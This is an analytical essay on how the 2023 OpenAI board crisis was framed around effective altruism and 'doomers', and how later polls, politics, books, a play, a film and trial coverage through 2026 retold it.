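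The researchers also gave people who had never heard of effective altruism a short description, which mentioned its support for work on risks from AI. Of these people, 64% reacted positively in 2024 and 57% in 2025. The decline was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. It came more than a year after the dismissal, so the OpenAI crisis is an unlikely cause.

Memories of the fraud were meanwhile fading. By early 2025 only 16% of US adults had heard of FTX, three percentage points fewer than the previous summer, while 62% had heard of OpenAI. Most Americans would have needed a lot of explanation to understand a comparison between the two.

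The story could still have done harm among the few people whose opinions matter a great deal to AI safety, such as officials, journalists and graduates choosing a career. People in some of these groups were several times more likely to have heard of effective altruism than people in the country as a whole, and a national poll includes too few of them to detect a change.

### What effective altruists reported

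Surveys of effective altruists come closer to separating the two scandals. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism found that about half of respondents had new concerns about the movement's leaders, central organisations and norms, though overall satisfaction had fallen only slightly.

A follow-up survey ran from 11 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return, to 3 January. Its 398 respondents rated the community 6.77 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.99 at the end of 2022. About three quarters of them explained what they were dissatisfied with. Of these, 13% (roughly forty people) gave FTX as a very important reason and 4% (about a dozen) gave the OpenAI board. People tend to remember recent events best, so if anything the timing should have led more people to cite OpenAI.

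More people complained about how the movement chose its causes (22%) than about either scandal, and 16% thought it paid too much attention to AI and the far future. Respondents also remembered being less satisfied just after the FTX collapse than they were when surveyed. Their recollections are unreliable, since people surveyed at the end of 2022 had reported higher satisfaction than respondents later recalled. But if they remembered correctly, either satisfaction had passed its low point before the OpenAI crisis, or the crisis did too little damage to undo the recovery.

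People who had left the movement in disgust were unlikely to answer the survey. Recruitment figures help a little. Leong (2024) asked on the movement's online forum how FTX had affected university groups, and received figures from the Netherlands, where 291 people completed an introductory course on effective altruism in 2022 and 212 did so in 2023, a fall of 27%. The OpenAI crisis can explain very little of this fall, because the dismissal came in the second half of November. However, one small country is limited evidence, and interest may have fallen for reasons unrelated to either scandal.

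Evidence about money and access is even thinner, but the two events clearly did different kinds of damage. FTX's collapse took away effective altruism's second very rich patron. The OpenAI crisis removed two people with ties to the movement from the board of the world's most important AI company. That loss of access was serious, but it happened because they lost the fight with Altman, and it would have happened however the press had described the crisis.

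### Dropping the label

Many effective altruists stopped using the name after the bad publicity. In the follow-up survey, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA altogether, and only 6% had stopped permanently. The researchers added these questions because of FTX, so the answers don't measure how much the OpenAI crisis contributed.

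If an organisation takes effective altruism's money and shares its aims but never mentions the movement, a suspicious outsider will think it is hiding the connection, and a critic can then present the connection as a discovery. The organisation may have good reasons for avoiding the label, such as employing people who are not effective altruists.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-founded effective altruism with MacAskill, told WIRED in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that the conflict had been coming for a long time. He said that if the nonprofit board had never really had any power over the company, exposing this was "probably a good thing". Like Tallinn, he was concerned with whether OpenAI's structure worked. Neither comment did much to answer the charge most readers had heard, that effective altruists had plotted against Altman.

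### An accusation against Anthropic

The label returned to the news in October 2025. David Sacks, one of the investors who had wanted an ordinary company to replace OpenAI's nonprofit, was by then President Trump's chief adviser on AI. On 14 October he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

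Sacks's accusation was close to Andreessen's 2023 complaint about "bootleggers", which had fitted Altman best at the time, but Sacks directed it at Altman's main rival, Anthropic. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post Sacks was answering, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Albergotti (2025) replied in Semafor's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that accelerationists found it convenient to treat the whole conversation about AI safety as one company's commercial tactic.

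Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, named effective altruism and treated it and AI safety as a single lobby. He shared one of Sacks's posts and wrote that the lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry about losing influence and credibility, Fortune (2025) reported. He may have been right that it had lost influence in Washington, but a new president had also taken office, which is a simpler explanation than anything that happened at OpenAI.

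The following month Sacks argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups campaigning for strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors from the movement, including Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

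The funding is real, and readers of these groups' reports ought to know about it. But Sacks needed evidence that the campaigners had changed the public's mind, and Weiss-Blatt's map shows only who paid them. People have many other reasons to distrust AI, such as the fear of losing their jobs. His version of the accusation also links Bankman-Fried to AI safety directly through funding, so it no longer depends on the OpenAI board, which in 2023 had seemed vivid proof of the movement's influence.

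The most serious use of the label came on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's models. In a post reproduced in *Department of War*, a page on the movement's forum, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He called its terms of service "defective altruism". He also directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and, as Common Dreams reported, declared that no military contractor could do business with it.

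Anthropic's reply, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), described the dispute as one about contract terms. The company said it supported all lawful uses of AI for national security except the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the day before that such uses were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do". A person can agree with him without having read any effective altruist philosophy, and many civil liberties lawyers would object to mass surveillance even if the technology were reliable.

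The legal fight suggests that the label was not the reason for the punishment. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the record supported an inference that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising its contracting position. She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Fortune (2026) reported that she ruled for the company again in August. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, so the dispute continues. If Lin is right, the government would also have punished a company with no link to the movement if it had refused as publicly as Anthropic did. Hegseth's phrase helped him explain the punishment to his supporters.

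### "Doomer" again in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned in a post that AI could cause human extinction. More than a hundred million people saw the post within a day. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, at first took the story at face value. He then argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) that Coxon had been a committed doomer before he joined the industry, and that a network of effective altruists had helped him stage his exit. David Sacks also suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

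If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, it weakens the popular version of the story, in which an ordinary engineer suddenly became afraid of his work. But it is little evidence that Coxon was insincere, and Goertzel conceded that his fears seemed "heartfelt". Press reports said that Coxon had left two months before his shares in the company vested. That is a costly signal of the kind Toner had written about in 2023, because someone who was only pretending to be afraid would probably have waited. People who want an announcement to be heard ordinarily plan it carefully, as companies do when they launch products.

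Later that month, Trump allies began a campaign to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. "Doomer" is the older and simpler insult, and it may be more useful in politics because voters can guess what it means, while very few can define effective altruism.

The campaign depended on Anthropic and the wider AI safety camp being on the same side. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement attacking Anthropic for taking grave risks with its own technology, and more than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the company sold shares to the public the next day at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale raised more than $81 billion, so a year of accusations from the White House had evidently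 not deterred investors. Critics of AI safety could still point to money connecting the company to campaigners for regulation, above all during that month's elections.

### The midterm elections

Both sides of the argument over regulation spent heavily on the US midterms of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted $27.9 million from groups close to technology investors and $44.4 million from groups that favoured stricter rules. Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the largest donors to the investors' network, Leading the Future. Brockman had resigned in protest when the board dismissed Altman. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit at the centre of the main AI safety network.

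If association with doomers or effective altruists strongly put voters off, Public First's support should have hurt the candidates who took it. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that safety groups had "won big" while industry groups had done badly. He was writing for Transformer, whose publisher has taken money from the Future of Life Institute, but others agreed about the industry's results. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races had gone to losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

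"Won big" is too generous to Public First, though. According to Gage, all four of the Democrats she lists it as supporting won, among them Scott Wiener, who as a state senator wrote California's AI safety law. Four of its five Republicans lost. The same network was paying for both groups, so the difference probably came from their party, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Party also helps to explain the industry's failures, since Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races Gage counts while backing Republicans. (Hashim counted only one of the three as competitive.)

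A third set of groups, which Gage calls AI populists, did best. All ten candidates they spent money against lost. These groups think the main problem is who controls AI, not whether it will escape control, which puts them closer to the AI ethics critics than to effective altruists. Most of their targets were Republicans too, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wave.

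Polls differ on how much voters cared. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of people in a New York Times/Siena poll named either as their most important issue in an open-ended question. These results can both be true, since people often agree that something matters when a pollster mentions it, even if they would not have brought it up themselves.

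Voters were clearest about data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI systems. They went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought this opposition had helped shape several important races. Someone who votes against a data centre may worry about electricity bills or noise and have no opinion about extinction. The results therefore show that restricting AI is popular, which helps AI safety advocates win allies, but they are poor evidence that the public shares the advocates' main fear.

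The elections are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that the OpenAI story ruined AI safety's reputation. Three years after the crisis, candidates accepted help from a network funded by Anthropic and still won, weeks after Trump's allies had set out to make Anthropic's chief executive the face of doomerism. The results don't show whether they would have won by more without that help. Hashim expected the new Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI within months, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models. The law would still need the signature of Trump, whose defence secretary had called Anthropic's terms of service "defective altruism".

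## Which version of the crisis is told now?

By the autumn of 2026, most people retelling the OpenAI crisis had stopped treating it mainly as a clash of philosophies, though people in Washington still used "doomer" as an insult. The retellers had more time than the reporters of November 2023, and those who came later also had sworn testimony. They disagree about whether the fight was over beliefs, Sam Altman's honesty, money, or who should control a powerful technology.

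### The two camps on stage and in print

Matthew Gasda's play *Doomers*, which ran in a small Manhattan art gallery in February 2025, is named after one of the camps. It is set in two closed rooms in the hours after the company MindMesh fires its chief executive, Seth. In the first room, Seth and Myra, who stands in for Murati, argue with the chief ethics officer and a Stanford lawyer about what to do next. In the second, the board discusses increasingly strange ways the world might end. Kulp (2025), in *Sam Altman's brief firing from OpenAI was so dramatic*, wrote that people could see the real affair as a nonprofit's last stand against money or as "a rogue board on a misguided quest", and that Gasda did not strongly favour either reading. Gasda said he wanted to show that these people were insecure and got hungry.

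Gasda had to invent much of the board. Stand-ins for D'Angelo and Toner share the room with a version of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a venture capitalist who sees no use for AI except pornography, and a young founder high on mushrooms. Gasda told Kulp that many of the real directors had been "quite opaque". Reporters had the same problem in 2023, and many also filled the gap with ideas from the movement they associated with the directors. A comedy can reasonably put Yudkowsky on OpenAI's board, where he never sat, but anyone who learned about the crisis from the play would think the board was more ideological than it was.

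Karen Hao co-wrote The Atlantic's 2023 article about OpenAI's "two ideological extremes", and she kept the two camps in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, capitalising their names. In the chapter "Gods and Demons", the Doomers are effective altruists and the broader AI safety community, while the Boomers are effective accelerationists. Hao writes that the clash between them would soon threaten to tear OpenAI apart. She also reports that funding for AI safety research backed by effective altruists passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years.

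Although Hao is a critic of the industry's present harms, she uses the labels that other critics objected to. She makes a different point with them than The Economist does. She writes that both camps were "preaching from the same bible", because both treated AGI as almost inevitable and claimed the moral authority to control its development. Torres similarly describes the conflict as a family dispute.

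Hao has some of the same trouble with the labels that The Economist had. She describes Dario Amodei's position as speeding up the development of AI while restraining its adoption, which does not fit well with a camp known for wanting to slow down. She also reports that many people could not tell which side Altman was on.

Hao's most useful contribution is to connect the camps with the distrust of Altman. Several techniques that later made OpenAI money began as safety projects, including the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Many Doomers came to feel that Altman had turned their work against its purpose. In their view, Hao writes, this "made him a pathological liar, a manipulative abuser, and his own threat to humanity". They could have sincerely believed he was dishonest and still have judged his dishonesty more harshly because of their beliefs about AI. That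 explanation fits Amodei much better than Murati, whose complaints were about management.

Hao's *Empire of AI* keeps the two-camp story as an account of a quarrel within a small elite, but gives more weight to that elite's power over everyone else. The book also has chapters called "Disaster Capitalism" and "Plundered Earth". In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side*, Hao wrote that nothing about Musk's lawsuit would change the companies' "imperial drive" to gather data and capital and to "exhaust and displace labor".

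### From the directors' beliefs to Altman's honesty

Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, also published in 2025, is a biography of Altman, so it treats the crisis as an episode in his life. Hagey explains the dismissal through the evidence Altman's colleagues collected about him and Sutskever's wait for a board that might act on it.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz raised the question of Altman's character in the title of their April 2026 New Yorker investigation, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" They had spent a year and a half on it, according to Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*. Introducing them on the radio, David Remnick said they saw the firing as a key to understanding Altman and the problems with his leadership, according to WNYC Studios. Reporters in November 2023 had instead focused on the directors' beliefs to explain the firing.

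The board had questioned Altman's honesty in its original notice, and Toner had spoken about it publicly in 2024, but the investigation brought the question to a much wider audience. In Italy, Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026) reported that the investigation portrayed him as "un bugiardo cronico", a chronic liar.

Safety remained part of the story. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), the law professor Kate Klonick interviewed the two reporters about three subjects: possible fraud, safety and alignment problems at OpenAI, and national security, including Altman's dealings in the Gulf. The interview presented safety as one of several matters on which the public needed to know whether it could believe Altman, whereas many articles in 2023 had presented it as the defining belief of the people who fired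 him.

The first half of the title, about who controls the future, explains why Altman's honesty matters so much. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, connected the two in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*. He asked readers to imagine a future OpenAI model that could help someone make a devastating biological weapon, and asked whether they would want Altman alone to decide if it was safe to release. Marcus wanted outside review of such decisions. By The Economist's definitions, that would be a doomer's demand, but a reader could support it without any interest in effective altruism.

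Stories about character can also become gossip. Pixel Envy admired the investigation but thought it sometimes read "like a petty drama of infighting", which the writer blamed largely on how insular and wealthy the people in it were.

### "Artificial"

The film *Artificial*, directed by Luca Guadagnino and written by Simon Rich, premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 and opens in American cinemas on Christmas Day. It follows Sutskever from age 17, when he walks into Geoffrey Hinton's office in Toronto, to his confrontation with Altman in 2023. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, describes an "upright, idealistic" Sutskever and a "forceful but duplicitous" Altman, and tells the story without mentioning effective altruists or accelerationists.

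The film keeps the conflict between speed and safety. According to The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn't pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI's origins*, the film's Altman has bet everything on speed, and the script suggests that sceptics such as Hinton "have a point". Much of the 2023 commentary portrayed the people who feared AI as fanatics who had seized a company, but the most prominent of them in the film is a kindly professor played by Mark Rylance. Viewers who first encounter the fear of advanced AI in this film will associate it with a Nobel laureate, and probably not with Sam Bankman-Fried.

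The "Feel the AGI!" chant was used in 2023 against the supposed cult that dismissed Altman, and is now used against Altman himself. Roberts treated Sutskever's chant as a sign of a cult. In the film, according to *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI* (Adams, 2026), Altman gets the company chanting around campfires and at parties, and turns his staff into "a cult of exactly one".

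Sutskever's character comes across rather better than Sutskever does in his own testimony. The A.V. Club describes the character as so earnest that he cannot lie, but the real Sutskever gathered his evidence against Altman in secret. He may have needed to, but an audience would probably like him less for it.

ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) complained that the film makes everything too morally "black-and-white". The same weakness is common in journalism about AI, and an analysis of mainstream reporting published by Tech Policy Press identified a "hero vs. villain" trope. Three years earlier, a LinkedIn user had portrayed Altman as a "Tech Hercules" returning from exile. The A.V. Club calls Garfield's Altman a Bond villain. These portrayals judge him in opposite ways, but both show one extraordinary man deciding what happens to AI.

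Reviewers thought the film was about more than his personality. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, thought ambition, fear and "the desire for control" made it compelling. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, compared it to *The Wolf of Wall Street*, but with the "dirtbag party boy" in charge of humanity's future instead of a brokerage. Cheshire asked, "Do we really want the planet's future in his hands?"

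Amazon's film studio produced *Artificial*, then dropped it. Esquire Singapore's *Why a Movie About OpenAI's Sam Altman Terrified Hollywood* points out that Amazon had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2026. An anonymous source told Variety that the film's scathing portraits of Altman and Musk had alarmed the studio, while Amazon said only that a different distributor would serve the film better. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but a company heavily invested in OpenAI still had a say in how millions of people would see the crisis. The film reached the public because another distributor, Neon, took it.

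### The trial as a contest between billionaires

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026 and put the 2023 dismissal back in the news as part of a story about money and power. The day after the dismissal, Axios had explained it as a "culture clash". In its 2026 article *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, Axios wrote that the trial had confirmed a growing fear that "money, power and personal rivalries" drive the people building AI. Its discussion of the dismissal focused mainly on the texts in which Altman begged to attend board meetings and on the board's merger talks with Anthropic. Axios treated those talks as another example of the leaders' power struggles, though reporters in 2023 could have presented them as proof of a plot by effective altruists.

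O'Brien (2026) observed in the Associated Press article *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that Musk and Altman agreed on one thing, that building AI would take enormous amounts of money. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle how far a nonprofit may restructure itself after making promises to donors and the public. The New York Times reporter Mike Isaac said in a PBS interview that many journalists were asking afterwards what they had learned. Coverage of the trial had been detailed, and KQED's reading list for listeners included a WIRED article about the fancy cushions people sat on in court.

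Andy Lee Roth of Project Censored, a group that monitors the news media, sharply criticized this coverage in Truthout. *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites* (Roth, 2026) drew its examples from 104 articles in major American newspapers. Roth found a great deal about the two men's personalities, their clothes and the markets, and almost nothing about how AI is shifting power in society. Journalists often asserted that the case would shape the future of AI, but rarely discussed whose future it would shape. He borrowed the journalism scholar Jay Rosen's rule that reporters should cover "not the odds, but the stakes".

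Roth gave examples but did not count how many of the 104 articles fitted his description, so he showed that such coverage was easy to find, but not how dominant it was. The reporters also had an excuse, because on the first day the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told Musk's lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks and that the court would not go into them. But newspapers do not have to follow a court's rules of relevance, especially after telling readers that the case will decide the future of a technology.

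Roth found an exception, a New York Times article that quoted Max Tegmark's remark that America regulates AI less than sandwiches. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Someone from the AI safety camp therefore brought regulation into the coverage, even though ethics critics had accused that camp of distracting the public from such issues.

The New Republic went further than Roth, arguing that Musk and Altman were on the same side because both wanted to keep democratic decisions from limiting their wealth and power. White and Torres had said something similar about effective altruists and accelerationists in 2023, but they pointed mostly to shared beliefs about the future. The New Republic's claim about shared interests is easier for readers to check, using lobbying records and campaign donations.

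### Do ethics critics do better in a story about character?

A story about Altman's character partly suits the ethics critics because it keeps attention on the people who build AI, as Bender and Gebru had wanted in their reply to the pause letter. ScreenAnarchy read the film as arguing that AI is dangerous because of its makers' moral failures. People who doubt that they can trust Altman may also ask who can stop him, which is close to Buolamwini's case for legislation.

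Often, though, the story goes no further than Sam Altman's character. The Verge concluded from the trial, in a headline on KQED's list, that "AI is led by the wrong people". This suggests that the right people could lead it well. A more honest chief executive would have greatly helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, but would have done little for an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system or an artist whose work a company had copied.

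The trial coverage gave a little more space to complaints about corporate power. Axios quoted Anthony Aguirre, the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, who said of the AI industry's motives, "It's power." It also quoted Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who wanted alternatives to a system in which a few companies and executives hold so much of that power. Aguirre's institute had taken one side in the quarrel of spring 2023, and Krikorian's complaint resembled one made by the other side. But neither man is an AI ethics researcher, and the article does not mention bias, data workers or artists.

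Hao has done better than most critics of present harms, largely because she wrote her own account. Her book gave her room to describe both camps and then argue that other people matter more, which is much harder to do in a quotation near the end of someone else's article.

### What is left of the 2023 story

Nearly every version still includes the tension between OpenAI's mission and its need for money, and the contrast between speed and caution. Retellings for a general audience have largely dropped the story of a secret plot by effective altruists and the idea of Altman as the accelerationists' champion. Accelerationists themselves have also become less prominent, even though much of the coverage during the week of the crisis presented their side as the winner.

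Some critics still think ideology is the main story, but they now accuse chief executives of acting on a strange philosophy, rather than the directors who tried to restrain one in 2023. In September 2026 the journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis argued that the press was wrong to fill its pages with the dangers of AI and should examine the TESCREAL beliefs of the industry's chief executives. Downes (2026), in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, called Jarvis's article overstated, crude and too long, "but it's not wrong".

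AI's supporters also now use the word "doomer" for new targets. The New Republic reported that they complain about doomers and NIMBYs (people who object to construction near their homes) when they accuse opponents of AI of serving an elite.
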